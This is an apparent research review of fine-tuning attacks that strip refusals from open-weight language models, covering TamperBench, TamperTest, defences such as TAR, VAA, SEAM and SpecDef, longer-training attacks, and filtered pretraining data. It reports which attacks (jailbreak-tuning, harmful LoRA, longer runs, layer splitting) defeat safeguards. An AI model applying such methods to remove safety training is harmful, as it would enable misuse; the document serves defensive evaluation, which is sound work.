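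The benchmark does not search over settings for the embedding attack, because one run takes about seven or eight times as much compute as a fine-tuning attack. The embedding attack's scores therefore come from a single configuration and may understate what it could do. The benchmark also measures harmfulness only once per trial, at the end. A related framework, *TamperTest*, monitors the model throughout fine-tuning and summarises the run in a single number, the tamper resistance integral. This could distinguish a model that loses its refusals immediately from one that loses them slowly, even if both end up equally harmful.

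### What the attacks did to 21 models

All 21 models in the KDD version scored above 0.74 for harmfulness after the strongest attack that met the capability limit. The models differ in family and size, and include base models (which have had little or no training beyond predicting text), post-trained models and five models with added defences.

Jailbreak-tuning was usually the most severe type of attack in both versions. This was more surprising in February, when only 100 of the 5,000 jailbreak-tuning examples (2%) were harmful. The small share was meant to imitate an attacker who has to get past a company's data checks. Those checks don't apply to open weights, so Hossain and colleagues made all the data harmful in the KDD version.

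The February version also reports that harmful LoRA, which takes less compute than full-parameter training, matched or beat it on the same data for 14 of the 21 models, at similar or better capability. Fine-tuning in French was about as harmful as the direct attacks. The embedding attack had a comparatively mild effect on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Benign fine-tuning did less damage than malicious fine-tuning but still raised harmfulness, with average scores of 0.34 for Qwen3-8B and between 0.41 and 0.62 for the versions of Llama-3-8B. A worst-case score hides this difference between benign and malicious fine-tuning, which is useful to a developer who worries mainly about accidents.

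The 21 models have at most about 8 billion parameters, and Hossain and colleagues extended the KDD tests to models with 32 and 70 billion. The results for the smaller models and the 2023 attack by Lermen and colleagues on a 70-billion-parameter model give little reason to expect that size protects a model. In the February version, Qwen3-0.6B-Base averaged 0.69 after malicious attacks, compared with 0.83 for Qwen3-8B-Base. The small model scored lower mainly because its answers were worse, since StrongREJECT rates the quality of answers as well as whether a model refuses. The two models refused at similar rates, 15% and 12%, and the small model would have scored about 0.80 if its answers had been as specific and convincing as the larger model's. Larger models may therefore score higher after an attack because they are more capable, even if their refusals are no easier to remove.

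### Opposite effects of post-training

Post-training turns a base model into an assistant and usually includes refusal training, which might make the model somewhat harder to corrupt. Hossain and colleagues found this pattern in Alibaba's Qwen3 models, but in Meta's Llama 3 the post-trained models were easier to corrupt than the base models. The figures below, from the February version, are the average harmfulness scores that the small trained StrongREJECT judge gave models after malicious attacks.

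| Model | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6B | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| Qwen3, 1.7B | 0.65 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3, 4B | 0.73 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3, 8B | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3, 1B | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3, 3B | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 0.70 | 0.77 |

The rubric judge's scores differ in the same directions. At 8 billion parameters, post-trained Qwen3 scores 0.74 and its base model 0.83, while Llama 3 scores 0.70 as a base model and 0.77 after instruction tuning. The worst-case scores are closer together, at 0.87 and 0.91 for Qwen3 and 0.88 and 0.82 for Llama 3. An attacker who tries every attack would therefore find little difference between the base and post-trained versions.

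The parts of the rubric score help explain the pattern. After malicious attacks, the post-trained Qwen3-8B still refused 19% of requests, compared with 12% for its base model, and its answers were slightly less specific and less convincing. Applying the scoring formula to these averages attributes about three quarters of the gap to refusals. For Llama, Hossain and colleagues say that instruction tuning mainly makes the harmful answers better, while refusal rates stay similar. This fits the 1-billion-parameter models, where the specificity rating rises from 3.90 to 4.35 out of 5, but it fits the 8-billion-parameter models less well, because a small drop in refusals, from 19% to 15%, accounts for about half of their gap.

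These results don't show that Qwen's developers know how to make safety last, because details of the models' safety training are not public and outsiders can't tell which part of it helped, if any did. The researchers also read ten answers from each of several models. Before any attack, post-trained Qwen3-4B refused five of the ten requests and answered the other five incoherently, so its low scores may partly reflect a poor fit between the model and the test prompts. In the KDD version, the researchers say only that such differences may exist.

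Base models are also an awkward baseline because they can get low harmfulness scores by failing to answer the question, which can make instruction tuning look dangerous by comparison. Before any attack, Mistral-7B-Base scored 0.33 and Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 0.65, but the base model often produced incoherent text. After a LoRA attack, both versions gave coherent replies to nearly all of the sampled requests.

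### Changing the judge

In some comparisons, the two StrongREJECT judges disagree about which model is more durable. These are the February averages for the four undefended 8-billion-parameter models after malicious attacks.

| Model | Rubric judge | Small trained judge |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Base | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 0.83 | 0.70 |

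By the rubric, Llama-3-8B-Base is the most durable and Qwen3-8B-Base the least. By the small judge, Qwen3-8B leads comfortably and Llama-3-8B-Instruct comes last.

The Llama figures may contain a copying error, since they are identical under both judges while the Qwen figures fall by 0.13 and 0.17. All four rubric totals match the ones calculated from the refusal, specificity and convincingness averages, so any error is probably in the small judge's column. In the KDD version, the small judge scored Llama-3-8B-Instruct 0.09 lower than the rubric did. Subtracting the same amount from both Llama models in the February table would still leave Qwen3-8B in first place, but Qwen3-8B-Base would be last under both judges. So of the changes at the top and bottom of the ranking, only the one at the top seems fairly reliable.

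It is hard to say which judge is right. Souly and colleagues compared both with people's ratings of 1,361 answers to jailbreak prompts. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.077 for the rubric judge and 0.084 for the small one. Much of that accuracy comes from answers that people rated zero, which are easy to score. On answers rated above zero, which are mostly what a successful fine-tuning attack produces, the errors rose to 0.196 and 0.244. Averaging over many answers cancels random errors, but not a judge's consistent bias toward one model family's writing style. The small judge was better at ranking whole jailbreak methods as people did, though, with a correlation of 0.90 compared with 0.85. A developer choosing between models whose scores differ by a few hundredths should probably use both judges and treat a disagreement as a tie.

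Souly and colleagues chose the 313 StrongREJECT prompts so that a person with internet access could write a good answer within an hour. This makes the answers easy to check and safe to study. However, a score of 0.9 from either judge shows only that a model will help with forbidden requests, and is weak evidence that the help adds much to what a person could find online.

### TAR and the capability limit

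Hossain and colleagues tested five defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using the weights that each defence's developers had released. The defences are TAR, ReFAT, Circuit Breakers, Triplet and LAT. During training, ReFAT simulates the removal of the model's internal refusal signal. Circuit Breakers and Triplet change how the model represents harmful content, and LAT trains the model against disturbances to its internal representations.

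In the KDD version, TAR's worst-case harmfulness was 0.12 lower than the undefended model's. Its MMLU-Pro score before any attack was about 0.18, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model. Guessing would score about 0.10 because the test has ten answer options, so TAR had lost more than three quarters of the original model's advantage over guessing.

For the February version, the researchers checked whether this loss was real. TAR scored 16% and gave no letter in 22% of its answers, often writing out one of the options instead. When a language model graded the answers by meaning, the score rose to 24%, still far below the 40% or more that the other defended models reached. So TAR had become worse at both following the answer format and answering the questions.

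The capability limit is almost certainly measured from TAR's own reduced score, so it would not penalise the defence for lowering capability. Hossain and colleagues define the limit as a relative drop from the "unattacked model", but do not say whether, for a defended model, this means the model with its defence or the original Llama. If it meant the original Llama, an attacked TAR model would need to score at least 0.405 to count, rather than about 0.16, and the attack would have to more than double its capability. That is very unlikely, yet they report high harmfulness for TAR under the limit.

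A low starting score also makes the filter less reliable. Ten per cent of TAR's score is about 10 of the 560 sampled questions. That is roughly the sampling error, so whether an attack on TAR counts could depend on chance. For the undefended model, ten per cent is about 25 questions.

A simple remedy is to set a second limit that applies before any attack. With $\theta_0$ for the undefended model and $\delta_0$ for the loss of capability a developer will accept in return for durability, a candidate is eligible only if

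$$U(\theta_c) \ge (1-\delta_0)\,U(\theta_0).$$

TAR would fail this test for any $\delta_0$ below about 0.6. TamperBench reports the two capability scores side by side, which gives a careful reader the same information. But someone who ranks the candidates by post-attack harmfulness alone would put TAR above the model it came from. In the February version, TAR's average refusal rate after malicious attacks was 32%, compared with 15% for the undefended model. Few developers would accept losing more than half of a model's score on a general test for that improvement.

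### Seven defences rebuilt from scratch

Released weights let researchers test a defence on only one model, with the settings its developers chose. For their KDD paper, Hossain and colleagues therefore re-implemented seven defences and first checked each one separately. Harmfulness in this table is the StrongREJECT score.

| Defence | Intended mechanism | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| Booster | Reduces how much one step of harmful fine-tuning helps the attacker | Harmfulness after a LoRA attack fell from 0.18 to 0.03 |
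| CRL | Groups the representations of harmful prompts so that the model cannot answer in detail | Success of an automated jailbreak fell from 15% to 5% |
| CTRL | Rewrites training data into more predictable text | Harmfulness after a LoRA attack fell from 0.58 to 0.37 |
| RSN-Tune | Trains only neurons that matter for safety and little else | No improvement, with the new code or the original |
| SDD | Teaches irrelevant answers, so that harmful fine-tuning also damages general ability | Resisted 10 harmful examples; lost MMLU-Pro accuracy after 50 or 100 |
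| T-Vaccine | Trains safety-relevant layers while disturbing their inputs | 7% harmful answers after training on data that was 10% harmful |
| TAR | Simulates fine-tuning attacks during training | Average harmfulness over five attacks of 0.717, compared with 0.760 |

Most of the defences had some effect in these checks, though Booster's result comes from an attack so weak that even the undefended model scored only 0.18. Hossain's team then applied all seven defences, at default settings, to three starting models and ran the sweep of attacks on each defended model. They conclude that current defences are largely unsuccessful under this kind of test. This resembles what happened to RepNoise and TAR, where a real effect under one attack was a poor guide to the effect under the next.

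Poor re-implementation could explain some of the failures. A defence can also need different settings on a different model, and the researchers changed some of the published ones. They raised the learning rate for SDD by a factor of 40 because the original value had little effect, and cut CTRL from 50 passes over the data to 5 because the longer run made the model forget too much. In a separate experiment, they tuned two of the defences against an attack, which carried its own risk of overfitting. But poor re-implementation does not explain the failures in general. RSN-Tune's original code did no better than the researchers' version, and their version of T-Vaccine had a lower rate of harmful answers than the 15% its developers reported. The five released models, which the defences' developers had trained themselves, also reached high worst-case scores.

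### What happened to Triplet

In the February abstract, Hossain and colleagues wrote that Triplet "emerges as a leading alignment-stage defense". They went a little further in the abstract of a version for ICLR, a machine learning conference, calling it "often the most robust and capability-preserving defense". In the KDD abstract, they don't mention Triplet and write that current defences "largely fail to withstand attack sweeps". The method is still in the paper, renamed CRL, for contrastive representation learning.

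The tests changed considerably between the February and KDD versions.

| | February version | KDD version |
|---|---|---|
| Examples in direct harmful attacks | 64, or 300 in French | 1,350 |
| Harmful share of jailbreak-tuning data | 2% of 5,000 | 100% of 1,350 |
| Longest run in direct attacks | 512 steps | 1,024 steps |
| MMLU-Pro questions | 140 | 560 |
| Defences | Five defended models | Five defended models and seven re-implementations |
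| Lowest worst-case harmfulness of any model | Above 0.68 | Above 0.74 |
| TAR's reduction in worst-case harmfulness | 0.21 | 0.12 |

The harsher verdict is most likely due to stronger attacks. In the February version, Hossain and colleagues increased the harmful data for a LoRA attack on an undefended Llama model from 64 to 3,000 examples, and the strongest runs produced more harmful models with similar capability. Trying other optimisers made no such difference. But the researchers changed many things at once for KDD, so it isn't possible to tell how much of Triplet's fall is due to the extra data, the longer runs or the new jailbreak-tuning mixture.

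The February results already gave reasons to doubt Triplet. It led because it reduced average harmfulness after malicious attacks by 0.25, but it reduced the worst case by only 0.01, so it would barely have hindered someone willing to try several attacks. Its score also jumped when the researchers raised the permitted loss of capability from 10% to 20%. The capability test had only 140 questions, so its sampling error was about as large as the 10% limit. Some of Triplet's apparent durability may therefore have come from attacks that narrowly, and perhaps by chance, exceeded that limit.

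Both abstracts could be right, because "leading" ranks Triplet against the other defences, while "fail" describes how much protection it gives. A developer who has to ship one of five models could reasonably act on the first claim if the ranking holds under stronger attacks. A developer deciding whether to release a dangerous model's weights at all needs the second claim, and in February would have had to find it in the worst-case column.

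## Defences tested under longer training

A developer must choose a defence before releasing a model's weights, but an attacker decides how long to train afterwards. Most tests of new defences stop the attack after a fixed number of steps. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) kept the attack the same but ran it for more steps. Every defended model became more harmful, and on one of the four models they used, the defences eventually made almost no difference.

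The idea of testing defences under longer training comes from earlier work on adversarial attacks. In 2019 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues advised testers to double the number of attack iterations and check that the success rate doesn't rise. Carlini's group saw few realistic cases in which an attacker could run 100 iterations but not 1,000.

### Rankings that change between one pass and five

Shorter tests showed signs of the problem. Chen, Han and colleagues (2025) introduced a defence called VAA in *Vulnerability-Aware Alignment* and compared it with three older ones, RepNoise, Vaccine and Booster. They attacked each defended model by training it on 1,000 examples, 100 of them harmful, for up to five passes, or 625 steps. The figures below show the percentage of Qwen2.5-7B's answers that a moderation model classed as harmful.

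| | 1 pass | 3 passes | 5 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 26.9 | 31.1 | 33.1 |
| RepNoise | 22.3 | 26.5 | 30.9 |
| Vaccine | 29.9 | 28.9 | 29.5 |
| Booster | 19.9 | 25.1 | 30.3 |
| VAA | 17.7 | 20.1 | 22.1 |

Booster's advantage over ordinary safety training shrank from 7.0 points after one pass to 2.8 after five, and its ten-point advantage over Vaccine disappeared. On a Llama model with 7 billion parameters, Vaccine was instead ahead after one pass (25.3 to 29.1, where lower is better) and Booster was ahead after five (25.9 to 27.7). VAA kept its lead throughout. Each score comes from 1,000 prompts, so a difference of a point or two could be chance, but the choice between Vaccine and Booster clearly depends on how many passes the test runs.

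### Two strategies and four loss templates

A useful attack has to make a model harmful while keeping it capable, so a defence can try to prevent either outcome. Zloczower and colleagues surveyed fifteen defences and sorted them by which outcome they try to prevent. Anchoring defences try to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour. Self-destruction defences let the model learn it, but try to make the harmful training ruin the model's general ability.

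They also reduced the fifteen training objectives to four templates. In the formulas below, $\mathcal{L}_h$ is the prediction loss on harmful answers and $\mathcal{L}_c$ is the loss on ordinary tasks. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}$ is the sum of $\mathcal{L}_c$ and the loss on refusals, so keeping it low keeps the model both safe and useful. The constants $\lambda$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights.

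In the robust-basin template, the developer looks for weights at which the model still behaves well after the worst change $\delta$ from a permitted set $\Delta$:

$$\max_{\delta \in \Delta} \mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\theta + \delta) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_c(\theta).$$

In VAA, for example, Chen and colleagues move the weights a fixed distance at each training step in the direction that most increases the loss, and train the model to refuse from there. Before training, they run a trial attack to find which refusals the model forgets most easily. During training, they draw more examples from either this group or the rest, depending on which the model is currently doing worse on.

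The information-removal template has nearly the same form as the RepNoise loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\theta) - \beta\,\mathcal{L}_h(\theta) + \alpha\,R_{\text{purge}}(\theta).$$

Here $R_{\text{purge}}$ is a penalty such as RepNoise's noise term.

In the look-ahead template, the developer simulates an attack during training and penalises what the attack achieves:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\theta) + \lambda\,R(\theta'), \qquad \theta' = \text{SimAttack}(\theta).$$

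Booster simulates a single harmful step of fixed length and penalizes the resulting drop in the harmful loss $\mathcal{L}_h$. For a small step, this drop is roughly proportional to the size of the harmful gradient, so Booster tries to make that gradient small. TAR follows the same approach but simulates longer attacks. CTRAP also simulates one harmful step, but it aims for self-destruction, training the resulting model to answer ordinary dialogue with a fixed error token.

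The coupling template, which always aims at self-destruction, ties progress on harmful data to losses elsewhere:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\theta) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{couple}}(\theta).$$

Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, do this in a defence called SEAM. Their coupling loss is the cosine similarity between the gradient on harmful data, $g_h$, and the gradient on ordinary data, $g_c$. If an attacker takes a small step of size $\eta$ down the harmful gradient, the ordinary loss becomes approximately

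$$\mathcal{L}_c(\theta - \eta g_h) \approx \mathcal{L}_c(\theta) - \eta\, g_h \cdot g_c.$$

When the two gradients point in opposite directions, the product $g_h \cdot g_c$ is negative and the loss on ordinary tasks goes up.

In Wang and colleagues' main test, one pass over 1,000 harmful examples at the highest learning rate cut the model's average accuracy on general tests from about 51% to below 30%. At lower rates the model kept more of its ability, but its harmfulness stayed low. They count a model as compromised if its harmfulness is above 10% and its accuracy is above 30%. The defence narrowly failed by this rule in another experiment, where they trained it on seven categories of harm and attacked with seven others. The weakest attack left the model with a harmfulness of 11.7% and an accuracy of 49.7%. The undefended model's harmfulness reached 27.1% under the same attack.

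### Why more training might defeat all four

Each template describes the attacker only in a limited way, as a set of permitted changes, the representations the model has during defence training, a short simulated attack, or a pair of gradients. Zloczower and colleagues argue that an attacker who keeps training will eventually move the weights beyond what the description covers, and that nothing maintains the protection there. The formula for SEAM, for example, describes one small step from the released weights. After that step, both gradients are different and may no longer point in opposite directions.

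This is a plausible explanation of why defences fail, but it doesn't prove that they must. Training for good behaviour inside $\Delta$ may also produce good behaviour some way outside it, and the templates give no distance at which that behaviour ends. A long attack could also stay inside $\Delta$ if its steps were small or partly cancelled each other out. A diagram in the paper shows the harmful loss as flat around the released weights and falling steeply further away, but Zloczower and colleagues call this one possible mechanism. They point out that the form of TAR designed to protect refusals, for example, need not flatten the harmful loss.

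The templates are also loose categories. The paper's table lists a defence called AntiDote under the robust basin, but the text puts it under look-ahead. So the argument is a reason to test for longer, but experiments are needed to find out how many steps a defence will last.

### One attack followed for 3,375 steps

Zloczower and colleagues applied six defences to each of four chat models: Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Zephyr-7B-β.

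| Defence | Strategy | Template | What the training aims for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine | Anchoring | Robust basin | Refusals that survive disturbances to internal activations |
| VAA | Anchoring | Robust basin | Refusals that survive changes to the weights |
| SAM-unlearning | Anchoring | Robust basin | Forgetting that survives changes to the weights |
| Booster | Anchoring | Look-ahead | Little progress from one harmful step |
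| CTRAP | Self-destruction | Look-ahead | Useless output after one harmful step |
| SDD | Self-destruction | Coupling | Fluent but irrelevant answers to harmful requests, which are costly to untrain |

The attacks used LoRA to fine-tune each model on 9,000 pairs of harmful requests and answers from BeaverTails. Each run made three passes over the data, in 3,375 steps of eight examples. That is 27,000 harmful examples, counting repeats, compared with 500 in the longest attack by Chen and colleagues. With three peak learning rates ($10^{-5}$, $3 \times 10^{-5}$ and $10^{-4}$), there were 72 runs on defended models and 12 on the four undefended models.

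The researchers tested the model at 21 points in each run, close together at first and further apart later. They measured harmfulness by using the small StrongREJECT judge to score the model's responses to 1,000 BeaverTails prompts that were not in the attack's training data. They measured capability as average accuracy on four multiple-choice tests, with 600 questions in all.

The early results need to be compared with the undefended runs, because the learning rate rises from zero over 337 steps and is still less than a third of its peak at step 104. A defended model that looks safe at that point may have had very little training. Its score is evidence that the defence works only if the undefended model is already more harmful at the same step.

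### Higher harmfulness in all 72 runs

In every defended run, the model was more harmful at the end than at release, by an average of 0.372 on the scale from 0 to 1. Most defended models became harmful during the first pass over the data, after about as much training as the undefended models needed. Zloczower and colleagues describe most defences as delaying the attack, but this timing suggests that the delay was often short.

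The defences did worst on Llama-3.1, where they gave almost no protection at the highest learning rate. The six defended models finished with scores between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the undefended model.

The 72 rises in harmfulness ranged from 0.022 to 0.520, so at least one attack achieved very little. The attacked models also differed in how useful they were. At the highest learning rate, Llama-2 defended with Vaccine rose in both harmfulness, from 0.013 to 0.393, and capability, from 0.451 to 0.537. Zephyr defended with CTRAP rose in harmfulness from 0.028 to 0.521, but its capability fell from 0.574 to 0.501. This loss of almost 13% is enough to fail the 10% limit in TamperBench, but it is far smaller than the collapse that CTRAP is meant to cause.

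VAA on Qwen3 came closer to a collapse. Its capability score fell from 0.455 to 0.255, about the level of guessing on questions with four options. Its harmfulness score rose to 0.363 partway through training, then dropped to 0.241. An attacker would keep the best checkpoint, so the final harmfulness score understates the danger if the model was still capable when harmfulness peaked.

### VAA on Zephyr

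One pairing of model and defence, Zephyr with VAA, withstood the longer training. Its harmfulness score stayed at or below 0.069 at every checkpoint and learning rate, even though undefended Zephyr was fairly harmful before any attack.

But the defended model was much weaker to begin with. It scored 0.425 for capability at release, compared with 0.664 for the undefended model, and fell to 0.378 at the highest learning rate. If guessing scores about 0.25, VAA had removed more than half of Zephyr's advantage over guessing. A developer unwilling to lose more than a third of a model's capability score would have rejected this one before attacking it.

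Its low harmfulness may have the same cause. The paper reports only average StrongREJECT scores, which don't show whether the model is refusing or answering badly. The TAR model's multiple-choice scores did not reflect the severe damage to its writing, which is a reason to read some of this model's answers before calling it durable. VAA also failed on Llama-3.1, and Qwen3 with VAA lost capability at every learning rate as harmfulness rose. The protection seems specific to the combination of Zephyr and VAA.

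### How far the result extends

Each attack ran once, with one seed, and Zloczower and colleagues built each defended model once. The results of attacks on RepNoise and TAR varied widely between seeds, so small differences between two defences in this experiment are weak evidence that one is stronger. But chance is unlikely to explain 72 rises out of 72.

All the runs used one dataset and one training objective. After the first pass, the model saw the same 9,000 examples again in the same order, so the later steps test repetition more than new data. The researchers say they can't tell whether VAA on Zephyr would survive an attack longer than the ones they ran. The early checkpoints also don't show how quickly a model could be broken, because they come from a learning-rate schedule designed for 3,375 steps, and an attacker planning a short run would raise the learning rate sooner.

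The researchers also treated the six defences unevenly. For Vaccine, VAA, SDD and SAM-unlearning, they chose settings using the same capability questions on which they later reported results. For Booster and CTRAP, they used the last checkpoint of the training run. None of the six defences uses information removal. SAM-unlearning was designed to remove biosecurity knowledge, but the researchers adapted it to refusals, so its failure here is weak evidence against the original method.

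### Turning a trajectory into a score

A run with 21 checkpoints produces a curve, and choosing between candidates requires a way to compare curves. The simplest method is to read off harmfulness at a fixed step, as most papers do. A tester can instead count the steps until harmfulness reaches some threshold. *TamperTest* uses an integral that combines safety $S(t)$ with capability $U(t)$ over a run of $T$ steps:

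$$\text{TRI} = \frac{1}{T}\int_0^T S(t)\,U(t)\,dt.$$

The paper's formula omits the division by $T$, but its published scores, all below 0.4, make sense only with it. Higher is better.

These methods can give conflicting results. In this invented example, two models have the harmfulness scores below and a constant capability of 0.60, and safety is one minus harmfulness.

| Step | 0 | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 |
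|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Model B | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

At step 500, B is safer, with 0.50 against 0.70. But if the threshold is 0.40, A looks more durable, because B reaches it by step 200 and A only by step 400. The integral, approximated with straight lines between the points, also favours A, by 0.45 to 0.35.

The last two results can change with the threshold or the length of the run. With a threshold of 0.60, A fails at step 400 and B never fails. If the run continues to step 1,000 and both models stay where they were at step 500, the integral falls to 0.31 for A and 0.33 for B, which reverses their order. Averaging over the run therefore doesn't remove the dependence on its length.

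The number of fine-tuning steps needed to reach a threshold is a natural measure when each step uses some of the attacker's resources, but it varies greatly with the learning rate. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) counted the steps models needed to answer more than 60% of WMDP's biosecurity questions correctly. A model defended with TAR took 66 steps at a learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-5}$, but at $10^{-6}$ it had reached only 31% when the run ended after 510 steps. An undefended Llama model took 10 steps at the higher rate and 93 at the lower. Since an attacker can pick the rate, the fair comparison is between the fewest steps each model took, which was 66 for the TAR model and 10 for the undefended one.

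The step count can also mislead when a model collapses. Rosati and colleagues stop a run if perplexity doubles, and their own defence, SpecDef, has a count of 10 steps at every learning rate because the model collapsed almost at once. They treat this as a success for the defence, but the undefended model has the same count because the attack succeeded in 10 steps.

*TamperTest* includes capability in its score. It multiplies safety by capability at each checkpoint and then adds up the results, so a model cannot score well by being safe at one checkpoint and capable at another. The framework runs four kinds of full-parameter attack for 500 steps and tests the model every 100 steps. Safety is the error rate on WMDP's biosecurity questions, and capability is the average accuracy on three general tests, with 100 questions for each test.

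Of the eleven models in the paper, Microsoft's Phi-3-mini scored highest, at 0.358, and TAR scored lowest, at 0.145 in the table and 0.161 in the text. TAR's safety averaged 0.917, meaning it answered only about 8% of the WMDP questions correctly. That is far below chance, so the model must often have failed to give a usable answer. Its capability averaged 0.144, and multiplying safety by capability correctly ranks it last.

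The differences in the middle of the ranking are too small to show which model is more durable. Latent adversarial training (LAT) scored 0.321 and undefended Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.316, a difference of 0.005, but changing the batch size from 8 to 4 moved the undefended model's score by 0.022.

*TamperTest* penalises self-destruction because it rewards a model for staying capable during the attack. That suits customers who fine-tune for their own purposes, but an attacker also wants a capable model. If an attack leaves an undefended model with a safety of 0.50 and a capability of 0.65, that checkpoint contributes the product, 0.325, to the score. A self-destructing model with the same safety and a capability of 0.25 contributes only 0.125, even though it is much less useful to the attacker.

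The worst-case score under the utility constraint, counting each checkpoint as another attack in the suite, is a better summary of how a defence holds up against a determined attacker. It would be 0.70 for A and 0.50 for B, and a longer run could raise these scores but never lower them. This summary ignores delay, so a developer who values delay should also report the number of training steps needed to reach a threshold score.

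### The theory of slowing an attacker down

If a defence could multiply the steps an attacker needs by a million, nobody would care that it only caused a delay. Rosati and colleagues examine whether this is possible. They start from standard results on gradient descent. Let $L$ bound how quickly the gradient can change as the weights move. It is at least as large as the sharpest curvature of the loss. A high $L$ forces the attacker to take small steps, because large ones overshoot. With the best constant learning rate, $1/L$, gradient descent brings the size of the gradient below $\epsilon$ within

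$$k = \frac{L^2\,\lVert \theta_0 - \theta_* \rVert^2}{\epsilon^2}$$

steps, where $\theta_0$ is the released model and $\theta_*$ a point where training would settle. For a convex loss, which has no separate valleys to get stuck in, a faster method due to Yurii Nesterov brings the loss within $\epsilon$ of its minimum in about $\sqrt{2L\,\lVert \theta_0 - \theta_* \rVert^2/\epsilon}$ steps. Making $L$ a hundred times larger multiplies the first number by 10,000 and the second by 10.

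Both formulas give a sufficient number of steps, so a larger $L$ weakens the attacker's guarantee without proving that a particular attack will be slow. They also assume a smooth loss, and a language model's loss is not convex. Experiments are needed to show whether real attacks slow down.

SpecDef raises the curvature directly. It multiplies the largest singular values (the factors by which a matrix stretches its inputs most) of a few weight matrices by a constant $\alpha$. It also inserts layers that cancel the change, so the model's answers stay practically the same, but training becomes unstable. When Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on BeaverTails with $\alpha$ at one million, every run collapsed within about ten steps.

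Smaller values of $\alpha$ helped the attacker. At the lowest learning rate, the undefended model took 293 steps to exceed a harmfulness score of 0.60. With $\alpha$ at 1,000, runs ended after 33 steps on average, with a mean harmfulness of 0.67, although at least one of the three seeds diverged. Rosati and colleagues explain that larger gradients help the optimiser as long as it remains stable. SpecDef also blocks harmless fine-tuning, which removes one of the main reasons for publishing weights.

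They then prove a limit on their own method and others like it. If inputs are bounded and the network's other components cannot amplify signals or gradients without limit, only the weight matrices can raise the curvature indefinitely. An attacker can undo this increase by splitting each matrix into a product of several. If the largest singular value is $M$, adding at most $k-1$ layers for each original one reduces it to $M^{1/k}$, or from one million to 100 when $k=3$. The defender can multiply $M$ by a thousand without harming the model, but the attacker then needs only a few more layers.

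Rosati and colleagues applied SpecDef, with $\alpha$ at ten million, to every layer of SmolLM2, a model with 360 million parameters. Undoing it took about ten times as many parameters. Memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes and the time per step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. Those increases could stop someone who weakens a model's refusals by accident, but they would hardly hinder a determined attacker. Rosati and colleagues therefore recommend such methods for settings without an adversary.

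They extend the conclusion to any defence that works by maximising the attacker's training time. This step is less secure than the theorem because it relies on their case against the other two ways of slowing training, which are trapping the attacker at a poor solution and placing the released weights far from any harmful solution. They cite evidence that such traps are rare and hard to find, and that fine-tuning usually needs to move the weights only a short distance. The theorem also doesn't cover defences like SEAM or SDD to the extent that they work by damaging the model, since faster training would only cause the damage sooner.

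## Filtered pretraining data as a contrast to safety training

The defences in earlier sections all start from a model that already has the knowledge or ability its developer wants to control. A developer can instead keep the relevant text out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tried this with biology related to biological weapons in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). Their filtered models withstood far more fine-tuning than models with defences added afterwards. But this result concerns what a model knows rather than what it is willing to do, which is the target of refusal training.

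### The filter and the models

The filter has two stages. First, a program searches each document for 6,178 scientific terms, which O'Brien and colleagues had a language model extract from papers on topics related to biological threats. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, more than 90% of the total, stay in the training data without further checks. A small classifier then reads the rest and removes any that it rates as having more than about a 1% chance of containing the unwanted material. The threshold is low because the researchers preferred removing too much to removing too little. Even the most compute-intensive version of the filter added only 0.83% to the computation used for training.

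O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 500 billion tokens (word pieces) of web text and then 50 billion tokens of richer material that included scientific papers. The strong filter used only the list of terms and removed 8.4% of the web documents and 9.4% of the later ones. The weak filter treated the web text the same way, but in the later material it used the classifier to keep some documents that the list had flagged, so it removed only 5.0% of that material's documents. A developer can't add this defence to a finished model, and each training run took about 15,600 GPU-hours.

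Before testing the models, the researchers had to fix WMDP's biosecurity questions, because always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. They dropped 405 questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version that hides the options from the model and measures which of the four answers it assigns the highest probability. These are the scores before any attack, in per cent.

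| Test | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biosecurity, options shown | 43.0 | 35.4 | 34.0 |
| WMDP biosecurity, options hidden | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| MMLU | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |
| Average of MMLU and three other general tests | 56.0 | 55.5 | 57.9 |

The strongly filtered model did no better than guessing when the answer options were hidden. With the options shown, both filtered models still scored about ten points above chance, so they had either kept some knowledge or used clues in the wording. Filtering hardly changed general ability, whereas TAR lowered its model's MMLU score by about ten points.

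### The attack

O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with Circuit Breakers, used alone and with latent adversarial training. They left out TAR because of its cost and side effects.

The attack data came from the collection of papers that WMDP's creators had used to write its questions, so it closely matched the test. Each run made two passes over this data, in up to 10,000 steps of 16 examples (305 million tokens), with a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$. The researchers ran the attack four times on each model, twice updating all the weights and twice with LoRA. They also tested the models with prompts that included a passage containing the answer.

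| Test | Unfiltered | Unfiltered with Circuit Breakers | Filtered | Filtered with Circuit Breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the papers | Had the knowledge already | Gave way after less than a tenth as much training as the filtered models | Resisted for up to 10,000 steps | Similar, perhaps slightly better |
| Answer in the prompt | Answered well | Resisted | Answered well | Resisted |
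| Both together | Answered well | Failed | Failed | Failed |

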